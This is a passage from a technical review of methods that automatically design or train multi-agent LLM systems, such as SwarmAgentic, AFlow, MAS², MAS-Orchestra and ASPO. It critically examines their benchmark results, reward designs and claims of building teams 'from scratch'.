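| Version | Teams | Rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call to the model | – | – | 6.2 |
| SwarmAgentic | 3 | 1 | 5.9 |
| SwarmAgentic | 1 | 5 | 6.3 |
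| SwarmAgentic | 3 | 5 | 6.4 and 6.7 |
| SwarmAgentic | 5 | 5 | 6.9 |
| SwarmAgentic | 3 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Full SwarmAgentic | 5 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Without restructuring the collaboration | 5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Without changing the agents | 5 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Without learning from failures | 5 | 10 | 8.4 |

The two large drops support the argument for improving roles and collaboration together. A search that could change only the agents scored half a point higher than a direct call, and one that could change only the workflow scored 1.1 points higher. The full search scored 2.6 points higher, more than the two gains combined.

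The evidence for learning from failures is much weaker. Removing it lowered the score by 0.4 points, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe as a significant loss. Yet their table lists two scores, 0.3 apart, for the same setting of three teams and five rounds. The score of 8.8 may also be partly due to luck. Going from five to ten rounds added 1.9 points with five teams but only 0.3 to 0.6 with three. Repeating each search several times would show how much of this variation is noise.

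The judge is another weakness. The program averages five grades for each text, which evens out random variation but not a model judge's usual bias toward longer texts. The same kind of grade guided the search, so the search could have favored designs that exploit the judge's biases. A panel of human readers would settle this, but the study has none.

The published creative-writing team contains useless steps, as do some designs from Meta Agent Search and AFlow. Four of its ten calls have no effect on the answer. The fourth call revises the outline, and the next four enhance it, confirm its clarity, compile a review and discuss the review. But the ninth call writes the paragraphs from the fourth call's outline. The model checks for redundant steps, but only as possible causes of a failure, and a useless step doesn't cause one. It also reads the team description rather than the program, so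 it would miss an error in how another call connected the steps when writing the code.

The same team, found with GPT-4o mini, also ran unchanged on four other models and beat all six baselines on each. Its lead over the best baseline was 0.9 points on GPT-4o, 0.4 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.3 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.2 on DeepSeek-V3. These tests used 95 tasks, and every lead except the one on GPT-4o is about as large as the gap between the two scores for one setting.

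### The price of having no domain knowledge

Zhang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their search uses no domain-specific templates or other prior knowledge, and that such knowledge could speed up convergence on tasks with a clear structure. They suggest adding it through the first prompt or through constraints on the search. They did not measure the slowdown, but their results on MGSM, the school maths set, suggest that a search from scratch gains little on a structured task when the executor is strong. With GPT-4o as the executor, the team scored 88.4 percent and a direct call scored 87.3 percent. With GPT-3.5, the team scored 65.6 percent and a direct call 28.1 percent.

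Hand-designed systems do very well on travel planning, a task where templates are supposed to fail. *TriFlow* (2025), a fixed pipeline that retrieves information, plans and then repairs the plan up to eight times, solved 91.1 percent of 180 TravelPlanner queries with GPT-4o. SwarmAgentic scored 32.2 percent with the same model and number of queries, though other parts of the set-up may differ. This weakens the claim that open-ended tasks have no useful template, because people who studied trip planning were able to build one, even though no general template for it existed when the search began.

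*ATLAS* (2025) draws this conclusion explicitly. It outperforms a rival that lets the model divide up the work, and credits this to an orchestration that people designed around the known difficulties, such as finding hidden constraints and filling gaps in the information. In its tests, a single round of checking raised the pass rate from 20.6 to 29.4 percent, and letting the system go back and search for missing information raised it from 31.1 to 44.4 percent. SwarmAgentic's search also found that checking helps, but its teams have no step that sends a plan back for repair or looks up missing facts.

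A system can learn domain knowledge from records of past runs instead of getting it from a person. *AutoRefine* (2026) extracts reusable skills, sub-agents and rules from such records. It solved 80.6 percent of 180 TravelPlanner queries, compared with 60.6 percent without the skills and 72.2 percent without the sub-agents. Removing the rules made no clear difference. Much of what a template supplies may therefore be learnable from enough past runs. SwarmAgentic keeps only its best teams and the latest plan, so it accumulates little.

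Newer travel benchmarks leave more room for improvement. On *TREK* (2026), the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2 percent of 533 solvable tasks. It almost never invented facts, but it met all of the traveller's stated and implied needs only about half the time. Assigning an agent to check one kind of need might help it meet more of them, although the benchmark does not test generated teams.

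### Later systems that start from little or nothing

*HyEvo* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from a workflow with one plain model call and no library of operators. The meta agent writes two kinds of step, model calls and ordinary code, and the code handles work such as checking the format of an answer. The search keeps two separate populations of designs for 40 rounds and copies the best designs between them every 15 rounds. Each new design first runs on half of the validation set, and only promising ones go on to the other half. The score weights accuracy at 0.9 and cost and speed at 0.05 each.

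The best workflow on MATH analyses the problem, solves it and uses code to check the answer's format. It calls the model again only if the check fails. This is a conditional branch, which SwarmAgentic's list of steps cannot express.

With GPT-4o mini, the system averaged 84.8 percent on the five benchmarks used to test MaAS, 1.2 points more than MaAS and 2.6 more than AFlow. Xu, Ye and colleagues took the rival scores from the MaAS experiments, in which AFlow had a weak meta agent. Their cost comparison is more convincing because they ran AFlow themselves. On MBPP, their workflow cost $0.08 per thousand problems, compared with $1.05 for AFlow's, and its accuracy was 1.8 points higher. Eight cents is about the price of one short call per problem, so the workflow found by this search from scratch seems to need only one call and some code.

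Validation scores also overstated these designs' performance. On MATH with DeepSeek-V3, the best workflow scored 80.7 percent in validation and 71.6 percent on the test set.

*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) generates a multi-agent system from a task description without searching over designs. It plans a graph of agents, looks up relevant material on the web, writes each agent's prompt and tools, and has a verifier check them before anything runs. When an agent's output fails a check during the run, the system decides whether that agent, an earlier one or the plan itself is at fault, and redoes only that part. It uses no seed agents or templates, although the web search brings in human knowledge about the task.

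With GPT-4o mini, it averaged 82.7 percent on AFlow's six benchmarks, compared with 80.3 for AFlow. Nearly all of the lead comes from MATH, where it scored 69.6 and AFlow 56.2. On the other five benchmarks it averaged 85.3 and AFlow 85.1, and on HotpotQA it was 4 points behind. Xu and Tai ran each test once. Removing the verification during construction cut its score on DROP, the reading test, from 82.7 to 75.6, below the 78.5 of plain chain of thought. An unchecked team written in one attempt can therefore be worse than no team, as SwarmAgentic's score after a single round also suggests.

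Other recent systems design a team for each task but keep some fixed material. *MetaGen* (2026) writes and revises roles for each question around a small fixed backbone. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) has a model plan the team and justify each role by what the task would lose without it, but fills the roles from a catalogue of agent profiles. Xu and Tai also plan to add light domain knowledge to their system, because they expect expert-designed teams to beat generated ones in some fields.

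## Training a model to write multi-agent systems

A search for a good design can cost hundreds of dollars and produces one program for one benchmark. It doesn't change the meta agent's weights, so the meta agent is no better at designing a system for the next task. Several groups therefore train the meta agent itself, running many designs and adjusting the model so that it writes better ones. The trained model can then write a separate system for each question without a new search. MaAS does part of this with its small controller network, which picks operators for each question.

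Training needs a signal that separates good designs from bad ones, which the methods get from finished examples, pairs of scored designs, or rewards for designs that work.

### Learning from finished examples

MAS-GPT (2025) takes the simplest approach. According to *MAS²* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), its developers fine-tuned a model on a large set of questions, each paired with a workflow to imitate. These examples don't show how much better one workflow is than another, or what to do when a program fails. In the EvoMAS tests, MAS-GPT's programs often failed to run.

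In *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) reran the released MAS-GPT model with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as executor. MAS-GPT scored 58.8 percent on the 2024 AIME problems, 43.3 on the 2025 ones and 63.5 on GPQA. Plain CoT-SC scored 57.5, 51.7 and 62.9. The scores are similar because MAS-GPT frequently fell back on CoT-SC, a hand-written pattern, when it could not produce a valid system.

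ARG-Designer also learns from examples, but it generates a graph of agents instead of a program. Many earlier trained methods start from a template graph, a full team in which most agents are connected, and then delete or reweight links. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Assemble Your Crew*, object that irrelevant agents often survive the pruning and that a new kind of agent needs a new template. ARG-Designer starts with an empty graph and repeats two steps:

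1. A small network reads the question and the team so far, and either picks the next agent's role from a list or stops.
2. A second network goes through the earlier agents one at a time and decides whether each should send its output to the new agent.

The probability of a finished graph G for a question Q and a list of roles R is the product of all these decisions:

P(G | Q, R) = ∏ᵢ [ P(vᵢ | earlier graph, Q, R) × ∏ⱼ P(eⱼᵢ | vᵢ, earlier graph, Q) ]

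Here vᵢ is the *i*-th agent, and eⱼᵢ records whether an earlier agent *j* sends it text. For a coding question, the model might pick an algorithm designer, then a programmer who reads the design, then a tester who reads only the code, and then stop. This requires three decisions about links, one for each pair of agents. A template with eight roles in a fixed order would begin with up to 28 possible links, and training would have to remove most of them.

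Li, Liu and colleagues built the training examples by running preset layouts, such as stars and chains, on 40 or 60 questions and keeping the graphs that gave correct answers. They then fine-tuned the model on simpler graphs, including pruned ones that still worked. This second stage cut the tokens used on GSM8K by 34 percent with little change in accuracy.

ARG-Designer averaged 92.8 percent over six benchmarks with GPT-4o as executor. G-Designer, the strongest method based on a template graph, averaged 90.0, debate 87.5 and a direct call 80.8. The gap to the direct call is suspicious, because Li, Liu and colleagues report 71.4 percent for a direct call to GPT-4o on HumanEval, while Zhang and colleagues measured 93.9 in the AFlow tests. That is higher than ARG-Designer's 91.7. The comparison with G-Designer is more useful, since both methods had the same setup.

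ARG-Designer generates the graph from scratch, but it takes the agents' roles from a pool of profiles that GPT-4 wrote beforehand, and its training graphs come from layouts that people chose. Li, Liu and colleagues show that the pool can grow without retraining, though they illustrate this with a single question, about a contract and an embargo. When they added a lawyer to the pool, the model put it at the centre of the team for that question.

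### Learning from scored pairs

ScoreFlow samples several workflows per question from a generator, runs them with an executor, and uses the scores to pair better workflows with worse ones. Direct preference optimisation then trains the generator to make the better workflow in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The generator therefore learns from failures as well as successes. People still choose the executor, which training does not change.

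MAS² applies the same idea to three meta agents, each a fine-tuned copy of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B:

- The *generator* writes a workflow with roles, tools and messages.
- The *implementor* assigns a language model to each role from a list.
- The *rectifier* watches the run and can change prompts, tools or the workflow itself.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed the rectifier because other trained systems run each design unchanged, even if a search engine goes down halfway through. The rectifier intervenes only when a step visibly fails or the run exceeds a budget, so a run that finishes within budget with a confident wrong answer would not trigger it.

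To collect training data, the generator writes four workflows for each question and the implementor fills in each one twice. A failed run earns 0. A successful run earns the average cost divided by its own cost, so a run at half the average cost earns 2. The value V of a decision is the average reward of all runs that pass through it. Each pair of decisions then contributes this loss:

loss = −ΔV · log σ( β · [ log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse)) ] )

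π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, σ maps a number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. ΔV is the difference in value between the two members of a pair, so pairs with a larger difference change the model more.

This reward strongly favours cheap designs. Suppose one system always succeeds at the average cost, and another succeeds half the time at a third of that cost. The first has a value of 1 and the second 1.5, so training will favour the less reliable system. That may suit users who can check answers and retry, but not most others.

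MAS² came first on all seven benchmarks in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests. It beat the next best method by 3.3 points on HotpotQA and 3.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, but by only 0.7 on HumanEval, 0.4 on MBPP and 1.2 on MATH. The abstract's figure of up to 19.6 percent over state-of-the-art systems matches MAS²'s lead over the average of five single models on HumanEval, where its lead over ScoreFlow is 1.1 points.

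Some of MAS²'s gain comes from its choice of models. It could give each role any of five models, while the scores for rival multi-agent systems are averages over runs with QwQ-32B and with GPT-4o. Replacing the trained implementor with an untrained Qwen3-8B lowered the MATH score from 71.3 to 65.3. The advantage shrinks when a strong model is available. GPT-5 mini alone solved 87.3 percent of MATH for $1.22, while MAS² reached 90.6 percent for $16.14 with GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro among its available models.

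In MAS², people still supply the list of models, the tools and the division into three jobs. The generator writes the workflow itself, so the method is less constrained than ARG-Designer.

### A small designer for a strong executor

In reinforcement learning, the meta agent writes a system, an executor runs it, and the result is used to update the meta agent's weights directly. Weak-for-Strong (W4S; Nie and colleagues, 2025) trains a weak meta agent this way to get better results from a strong executor. The small model is affordable to train, and the large one can be used through an API. W4S builds its systems as code over several steps, so it is not limited to a predefined set of agents. However, Ke and colleagues argue that methods that write code tend to use simple sub-agents, such as chain of thought, because the meta agent must often reproduce a sub-agent's full code to use it. They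 also expect learning over several steps to favour local improvements over a good overall plan.

Their own system, MAS-Orchestra, therefore hides the sub-agents' code and writes the whole design in one step. For a question about a bridge, a simplified design could look like this:

```yaml
agents:
  search_1: {type: SearchAgent, input: "Find who designed the bridge."}
  search_2: {type: SearchAgent, input: "Find when the bridge opened."}
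  final:    {type: CoTAgent, input: "Answer from both findings."}
links:
  - search_1 -> final
  - search_2 -> final
```

A fixed program reads the design and runs it. The meta agent is Qwen-2.5-7B, and GPT-OSS-120B does the work. The only reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares designs for the same question:

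advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Each group has 32 designs. If 8 of them succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a score of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 32 succeed or all fail, the group provides no training signal. With 64 questions per batch, one training step takes about 2,000 system runs, so two steps use roughly as many as a full Meta Agent Search.

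The table gives average scores over eight runs, in percent:

| System | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | HotpotQA | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.5 | 33.6 | 1.1 |
| Debate | 62.1 | 57.5 | 64.1 | 36.9 | 0.8 |
| Search agent | – | – | – | 46.4 | 8.6 |
| AFlow | 62.5 | 53.3 | 65.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5 as designer, no training | 55.0 | 47.7 | 59.0 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
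| MAS-Orchestra | 66.3 | 61.3 | 65.2 | 49.0 | 11.0 |

The GPT-5 row is good evidence for training. GPT-5 is a much stronger model, but without training for this job it designed worse systems than the trained 7B model did, and on three of the five benchmarks its systems did worse than plain chain of thought. AFlow scores slightly higher than MAS-Orchestra on GPQA, even with the same 7B model as its meta agent, so MAS-Orchestra does not win everywhere, contrary to what Ke and colleagues claim. Its lead over debate on each AIME set is only about one problem out of 30.

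On AIME, the meta agent learned only to route problems. After 20 training steps, it handed each problem to a single ready-made agent, mainly self-refine or debate, which were the two best sub-agents on the 2024 problems when run alone. On BrowseComp-Plus, it learned a more elaborate design, with three or four parallel searches and an agent to combine the findings.

People also constrain the design through the set of actions the model can take, which now serves as the template. They supply the pool of sub-agents (chain of thought, CoT-SC, debate, self-refine and a search agent), and the meta agent can only choose among these, write their inputs, name the debaters and link them together. People set whether the model may use one sub-agent or many, and Ke and colleagues allowed only one for AIME and GPQA.

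Ke and colleagues report that MAS-Orchestra is more than ten times as efficient as rival systems, but their figures are hard to reconcile. For the 30 AIME 2024 problems, they count 51 model calls for MAS-Orchestra, 112 for self-refine alone and 332 for debate alone. A system that hands every problem to either self-refine or debate should need about as many calls as self-refine alone, plus its own.

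They also built a synthetic benchmark, MASBench, to test when using several agents helps. With a 7B model as sub-agent, the trained designer's systems beat a single agent on most kinds of task, but not on long chains of dependent steps. With GPT-OSS-120B as sub-agent, they won only on questions that contained planted false statements, where the single agent scored close to zero. But the designer had been trained on questions with planted statements, while the single agent had received no training. When the researchers left those questions out of the designer's combined training data, its score on them also fell to nearly zero. Training on planted statements therefore explains the result at least as well as the use of several agents does.

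### Training the designer and the executor together

ScoreFlow's results depend heavily on the executor. With GPT-4o and QwQ-32B as executors, it was the strongest rival to MAS² on several benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B as executor, in the tests for *MetaAgent-X*, it averaged 27.7 percent on six maths and coding benchmarks, against 27.2 for a single agent. *MetaAgent-X* argues that a frozen executor limits what any designer can achieve. Its system, released in May 2026, uses one model as both designer and executor and trains it in both roles.

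Training starts with imitation. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote workflows after seeing examples from a bank of templates, which includes a single agent, an ensemble with voting, a solver with a critic and a solver with a tester. The team kept the runs that gave right answers and fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on them. These runs provided about 3,000 examples of designing workflows and 8,000 of executing them.

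In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes four designs for each question and runs each four times. These 16 runs help distinguish bad designs from bad execution. The designer's reward for each design is the average over its runs, normalised as above. If the four designs succeed in 4, 2, 2 and 0 of their runs, the first gets about +1.4, the middle two get 0 and the last gets −1.4. The executor's reward comes from the individual runs, so a successful run counts in its favour even if the design is mediocre. A smaller bonus rewards correct formatting and messages that pass on only the relevant results.

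The two jobs then take turns, with 30 training steps each. The team needed this schedule because training on both at once made the model collapse into repeating meaningless tokens. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks each for the 8B model. The first row follows from the team's separate results for the model before reinforcement learning:

| What reinforcement learning trained | Maths (%) | Code (%) |
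|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| Designer only | 38.6 | 27.5 |
| Executor only | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| Both at once | 36.7 | 25.2 |
| Both in turns | 44.8 | 32.0 |

Training the designer alone added about 1 point on maths and half a point on code. This weakens the case for training mainly design skill, at least with an executor this small. Most of the benefit on code came from a better executor. On maths, the two kinds of training helped far more together than separately, which supports the team's case for joint training.

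MetaAgent-X averaged 38.3 percent across all six benchmarks with the 8B model, compared with 32.2 for MaAS and 29.1 for a single agent trained with GRPO. The single agent never saw the DeepSeek examples, and imitation alone had raised the average from 27.2 to 32.2. A single agent trained with the same examples and the same reinforcement learning would be a fairer comparison, but the team did not test one. The largest reported gain, 21.7 points, is over an untrained single agent on AIME 2024, where MaAS scored higher than MetaAgent-X (45.8 against 40.0).

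The trained designer writes Python with prompts suited to each question, and 77.5 percent of its agents had a unique prompt. The structures varied much less. On all six benchmarks, essentially every workflow was a single agent, a solver with a reviewer, or an ensemble with a judge. On AIME, reinforcement learning shifted the designer from ensembles towards solvers with reviewers, which came to make up at least 70 percent of workflows. The template bank already contained all three patterns, so the model learned when to use each human-designed pattern and how to word its prompts.

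### Rewarding parts of a design

A reward for the final answer gives every step of a successful system equal credit. *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this problem with ASPO. Its meta agent is a small graph network, not a language model. Starting from the question, it builds a graph of at most five layers. For each step, it chooses whether zero, one or two steps follow and which of ten operators they use.

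ASPO gives each answer in the graph a quality score Q, which adds its correctness to its similarity to a reference solution. The reward for adding steps is the improvement they bring:

r = Q(new answers, combined) − Q(previous answer)

G = r + 0.95 × (average G of the steps that follow) − 0.01 × cost

Suppose a first attempt is wrong but resembles the reference, with Q = 0.5. A refining step corrects it and raises Q to 1.8, and a debate then leaves the answer unchanged. If each step costs one unit, the reward is about 1.28 for adding the refining step and −0.01 for adding the debate. The reward for stopping is 0, so the policy learns to refine and then stop. A reward based only on the final answer would have credited the debate as well. Searches that score only accuracy also don't penalize unnecessary steps.

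ASPO's second idea is to favor training questions that the system solves only some of the time. In a test on 210 MATH questions over six passes, the system solved 90 every time and never solved 54, and the policy learns little from either group. ASPO estimates the chance *p* of solving each question and samples questions in proportion to p(1 − p), which is highest when *p* is one half. When it draws a question the system has never solved, it allows three attempts instead of one, in case a better design exists.

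With GPT-4o mini as executor, ASPO scored highest on all six benchmarks, averaging 78.2. DyLAN, which selects a team by having agents rate one another, had the next best average at 74.1. Chain of thought averaged 71.6 and AFlow 71.0. The most informative comparison is with MaAS and two similar methods, which had the same ten operators as ASPO. ASPO beat the best of these three by 2.3 to 5.8 points on every benchmark, so better training can get better results from the same human-designed operators.

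An ablation on three benchmarks supports both ideas. Replacing the rewards for parts with one reward for the whole system lowered the score by 3.1 points, and returning to uniform sampling lowered it by 2.7. The effect of sampling looked much larger on the MATH training questions, where accuracy reached 74.3 percent with non-uniform sampling and 59.5 percent with uniform sampling. ASPO scored 57.9 percent on the MATH test set, so the policy seems to have partly learned which designs suit those particular training questions.

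ASPO is also cheap to train and run. On three benchmarks, training cost $0.46 to $7.37 and running the test sets cost $0.05 to $1.11. MaAS was cheaper to run on all three but scored 2.3 to 7.3 points lower. After training with GPT-4o mini, ASPO's policy still outscored the four strongest rivals on the three benchmarks when DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5.6 Terra replaced GPT-4o mini.

The single-agent baselines are only a direct call and one chain of thought. Neither can run code or look up Wikipedia, as two of ASPO's operators can, and Xu, Fan and colleagues did not test CoT-SC. They acknowledge that ASPO needs reference solutions for training and that its abilities are limited to the operator pool. Extra attempts on hard questions can find new combinations of the ten operators, but not new operators.

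## What each method is given by hand, and what counts as from scratch

ASPO's developers openly limit its designs to ten operators that people wrote. Other groups say that their systems work from scratch, and it is often unclear how much human help they still count as scratch. In an appendix to *SwarmAgentic*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues at least define the phrase. They judge systems on three criteria:

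- *From-scratch agent generation.* The method writes complete agents, including their roles and decision logic, without ready-made functional modules such as operators. It may reuse a minimum of task-neutral scaffolding, for example the code that passes text in and out, but it must generate every task-specific strategy itself.
- *Self-optimising functionality.* The method improves an agent's own role or instructions in response to feedback, and does more than rewire the workflow.
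- *Self-optimising collaboration.* The method can add, remove and reorder steps, and change which agent receives which output.

They applied the criteria to eight systems, and only their own met all three. These are the verdicts on five of the others:

| System | Optimises its agents | Optimises collaboration | Why it fails on from-scratch generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAgents | yes | yes | Four hard-wired manager roles plan, evaluate and hand out the work |
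| EvoAgent | yes | no | It mutates a specialist agent that a person wrote |
| AgentSquare | yes | no | It recombines and mutates modules from 16 existing agents |
| AFlow | yes | yes | It assembles workflows from a fixed set of operators |
| Meta Agent Search | yes | yes | It starts from seven hand-written seed agents |

The verdicts on EvoAgent and AgentSquare are easy to accept, but the other three are harder to defend. *OptiMAS* (2026), which presents a rival optimiser, also describes EvoAgent as growing its personas from a single template that the user provides. Randomly combining AgentSquare's human-written modules gives agents as good as the best hand-made ones.

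### Testing the verdicts

Hu and colleagues mark the seeding of the archive as optional and ran their search with an empty archive on four benchmarks. The verdict on Meta Agent Search therefore applies to its usual settings, not to the method. Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe the new agents from Meta Agent Search as mutated variants of the seeds, but the meta agent writes a whole program each time and replaces any design that it judges too close to the archive. They gave Meta Agent Search all seven seeds, adapted the role-based ones to each task, and never ran it without seeds, so their results can't show whether the seeds limited the search.

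For AFlow, they list the operators as Generate, Revise, Ensemble and Test, but leave out Custom, the operator whose prompt the meta agent writes. AFlow says a search can build workflows from Custom alone, starting from the blank template. But in the main experiments, a person chose the operators for each kind of task. The verdict is therefore right about AFlow as its developers normally run it, but wrong about what it can do.

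AutoAgents does not meet the definition of "from scratch" because its managers are predefined. A Planner drafts the team, an Agent-Observer and a Plan-Observer criticise the draft, and an Action-Observer adjusts the plan during the run. SwarmAgentic also has fixed prompts for drafting a team, finding its flaws and rewriting it, so three of the four managers do much the same work as its update routine. AutoAgents uses its managers for every task, whereas SwarmAgentic's routine finishes before anyone uses the team, but the definition doesn't specify when predefined logic has to run.

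Zhang, Lin and colleagues add that AutoAgents cannot handle a task like TravelPlanner effectively, but they did not include it as a baseline. They also justify the collaboration criterion by saying that teams often need to revise their plans mid-run. AutoAgents can do this, but a finished SwarmAgentic team can't.

The definition causes trouble partly because it combines two questions: whether a person supplied a ready-made way of reasoning, and whether that material is specific to the task. An Ensemble operator is ready-made but works on nearly any task. The same is true of the instruction to think step by step, which is in the fixed prompt of every SwarmAgentic agent. Chain of thought is also one of the seeds in Meta Agent Search, but that search can drop it, while no step in SwarmAgentic's search can remove that instruction.

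Still, the distinction between scaffolding and operators is somewhat useful. A function that calls a model contains no advice on how to solve a problem, while a hand-written debate between agents does. But a lot of human-supplied material falls between these two.

### What people supply

SwarmAgentic has a lot of this intermediate material. Its `Role` and `Team` classes store the agents and pass text between them. The fixed agent prompt has slots for the role, the task and the other agents' outputs. It ends with instructions to think step by step and keep the answer under 100 words, even though some roles have to write four paragraphs or a multi-day itinerary.

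The prompt for designing a team requires a linear sequence of roles that ends with an integrating role. The prompt that turns the design into a program includes a worked example. The revision prompts list seven types of flaw and eight permitted operations. When a plan modifies a role, the model may rewrite the role's policy but not its responsibility, so giving an agent a different job requires deleting the role and adding a new one.

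All of this is task-neutral, so it passes the definition. It also shapes every team that the search can find. A yes-or-no label hides this, and a list of human inputs is more informative. A dash means that a person does not have to supply that input:

| Method | Scoring | Framework code | Prompt skeleton | Operators or modules | Seed agents | Fixed roles or order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAgents | Observers comment on the plan | Planning and dispatch logic | A loop of thinking, planning, acting and reflecting | – | – | Four managers |
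| EvoAgent | A model filters the new agents | Taken from a host system such as MetaGPT | Taken from the starting agent | – | One specialist | The host's order of work |
| AgentSquare | Task score | Agent loop and module interfaces | Inside the modules | Modules from 16 agents | The same 16, in parts | Planning comes first |
| AFlow | Task score | Workflow and node classes | Inside the operators | Up to seven, chosen per task | – | – |
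| Meta Agent Search | Task score | Under 100 lines, plus two tools on ARC | Role, inputs, instruction, JSON reply | – | Five or seven, optional | – |
| SwarmAgentic | Task score | `Role` and `Team` classes | Full agent prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | – | – | A straight sequence, integrator last |

Every method has some human input, and the methods differ mostly in where it enters. With an empty archive, Meta Agent Search arguably starts with less human input than SwarmAgentic, since its meta agent can write loops, branches and its own instructions. But the framework code can still contain useful human decisions about how to solve a task. On ARC, Hu and colleagues decided that the agents would write programs, and supplied the two tools for running them.

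The table leaves out the sample tasks. The search by Zhang, Lin and colleagues has to run its teams on sample tasks, although they say their system needs only a task description and an objective function. They used nine travel queries, five writing tasks and 128 maths questions. The other searches that use a task score need samples too.

For someone with a new task, it may be more useful to separate what people write once from what they write again for every task. SwarmAgentic uses the same classes and prompts for travel planning and maths, so the user supplies a description, a scoring rule and some examples. AFlow's users must also pick or write operators. Meta Agent Search needs a domain description, and its role-based seeds need adapting if they are kept. So the claim that SwarmAgentic removes human work is more convincing if it means less effort per task than if it means starting from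 nothing.

### What the meta agent already knows

A model can still know the seed designs from its training data after they are removed from the archive. SwarmAgentic's meta agent, GPT-4o mini, came out more than a year after the papers that introduced self-refine and debate, so its training data almost certainly included descriptions of both. Hu and colleagues openly rely on this kind of knowledge, telling the model in their main prompt that it is "deeply familiar with prompting techniques and the agent works from the literature".

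AFlow's prompt is more specific. It suggests reviewing, revising, ensembling, "selfAsk" (a published technique in which the model asks itself follow-up questions), and machine learning methods such as decision trees and clustering. The starting teams that SwarmAgentic generates at low temperature also rely on the model's knowledge of established patterns.

I think knowledge from training is fair when measuring how much work the method saves, since a human engineer also reads papers before designing a system. But it matters when judging whether these searches invent anything. If a search begins with no seeds and returns a solver, a critic and a vote, the model has probably recalled a published design.

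### Why designers supply so much

Hu and colleagues say that a meta agent could in theory program everything from scratch, but that withholding basic functions and existing tools is "inefficient in practice". They would like to give the search more existing parts, such as search engines and functions from LangChain, a popular library for building agents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues judge that the method falls short of a standard that Hu and colleagues did not set out to meet.

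Inefficiency matters because these searches try only 20 to 55 designs. Suppose that one free-form proposal in fifty is a good design, and that a set of operators raises this to one in ten. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for others like them:

| Rounds | Chance of finding a good design without operators | Chance with operators |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 88% |
| 200 | 98% | almost 100% |

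If the search runs long enough, hand-written operators make almost no difference, unless they exclude the best design, in which case they make the result worse. But at Meta Agent Search's rate of $300 for 30 rounds, 200 rounds would cost about $2,000 per benchmark. Writing a few operators by hand is cheaper, at least for someone who already knows which ones to write.

The searches may also learn little from their own attempts. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, repeated Hu and colleagues' set-up with the same seven seeds and 30 rounds. They varied what the meta agent saw before each proposal, and averaged three searches per benchmark. The scores are for the best agent on the test set:

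| What the meta agent saw | MGSM | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No search (best seed agent) | 38.4 | 49.0 |
| All earlier designs, as in Meta Agent Search | 41.2 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven seeds | 51.8 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 53.5 | 55.2 |

A meta agent that ignored everything it had already designed did better than one that read the whole archive. With only three searches, and MGSM scores that varied by several points between them, the gap could be partly luck. If it is real, the growing archive adds little or even hurts, and the search depends heavily on the seeds and the model's own knowledge, which is a good reason to choose the seeds carefully. Showing the model only the best designs so far also beat the full archive, but did no better on average than 30 separate attempts to improve on the seeds.

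El and colleagues also found that the generated agents tend to answer the same questions correctly, so thirty designs may contain fewer than thirty different ideas. They acknowledge that their measure somewhat exaggerates the overlap, because two agents that both score highly will get many of the same questions right whatever their designs.

Broken code also wastes rounds. Hu and colleagues report that listing common mistakes in the prompt improved the code. Hu, Zhang and colleagues chose EvoMAS's structured form to reduce broken code too.

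*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) leaves more of the work to the meta agent, which must build other agents within a time limit, with access to a scorer. The weaker meta agents often settled early on a poor approach and used their remaining attempts to fix trivial errors in the code that connects the parts. They rarely kept track of time, and some lost all their results when the limit expired. The successful ones thought longer between submissions and used the scorer sparingly. Framework code and templates spare a model the work of repairing connecting code, so they may partly make up for weaknesses in the models of 2024, and stronger meta agents may need less of them.

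### How to measure it

"From scratch" would have a measurable meaning if researchers listed the human inputs, removed one kind at a time, and reported how much the score fell, while keeping the meta agent, executor and budget the same. Each comparison would also need several complete searches, because one lucky early design can change the rest of a search. El and colleagues list this divergence between searches as a source of randomness, separate from the noise in testing a finished agent.

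For SwarmAgentic, such a test could delete the step-by-step instruction from the agent prompt, allow loops in the workflow, or replace the seven flaw types with an open question about what went wrong. The SwarmAgentic paper tested removing parts of the search procedure, such as learning from failures, but never these supplied materials. Hu and colleagues and the AFlow paper each removed one input, the former by testing an empty archive and the latter by searching without operators.

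Removing one input can give a misleading result if another input contains the same idea. AFlow's search produced a structure like an ensemble when it had no operators, and AFlow calls this a significant step towards full automation. But the optimiser's prompt explains what an ensemble is and recommends it, so unless that passage was also removed, the search had a description of the answer. A better test would remove the ensemble operator and the passage separately and then together. If the score falls only when both are missing, either one is enough to maintain it.

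The knowledge in the meta agent's weights is harder to remove. Researchers could run the same search with older and newer models as the meta agent, or use tasks with newly invented rules for which no published workflow exists. Both tests are imperfect, because newer models are also better programmers and general patterns such as checking an answer help on almost any task. But if a search still gained a lot on tasks with new rules, without seeds, operators or a list of techniques in the prompt, it would be fair to call it "from scratch".

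## Do seed agents and operators help or hinder the search?

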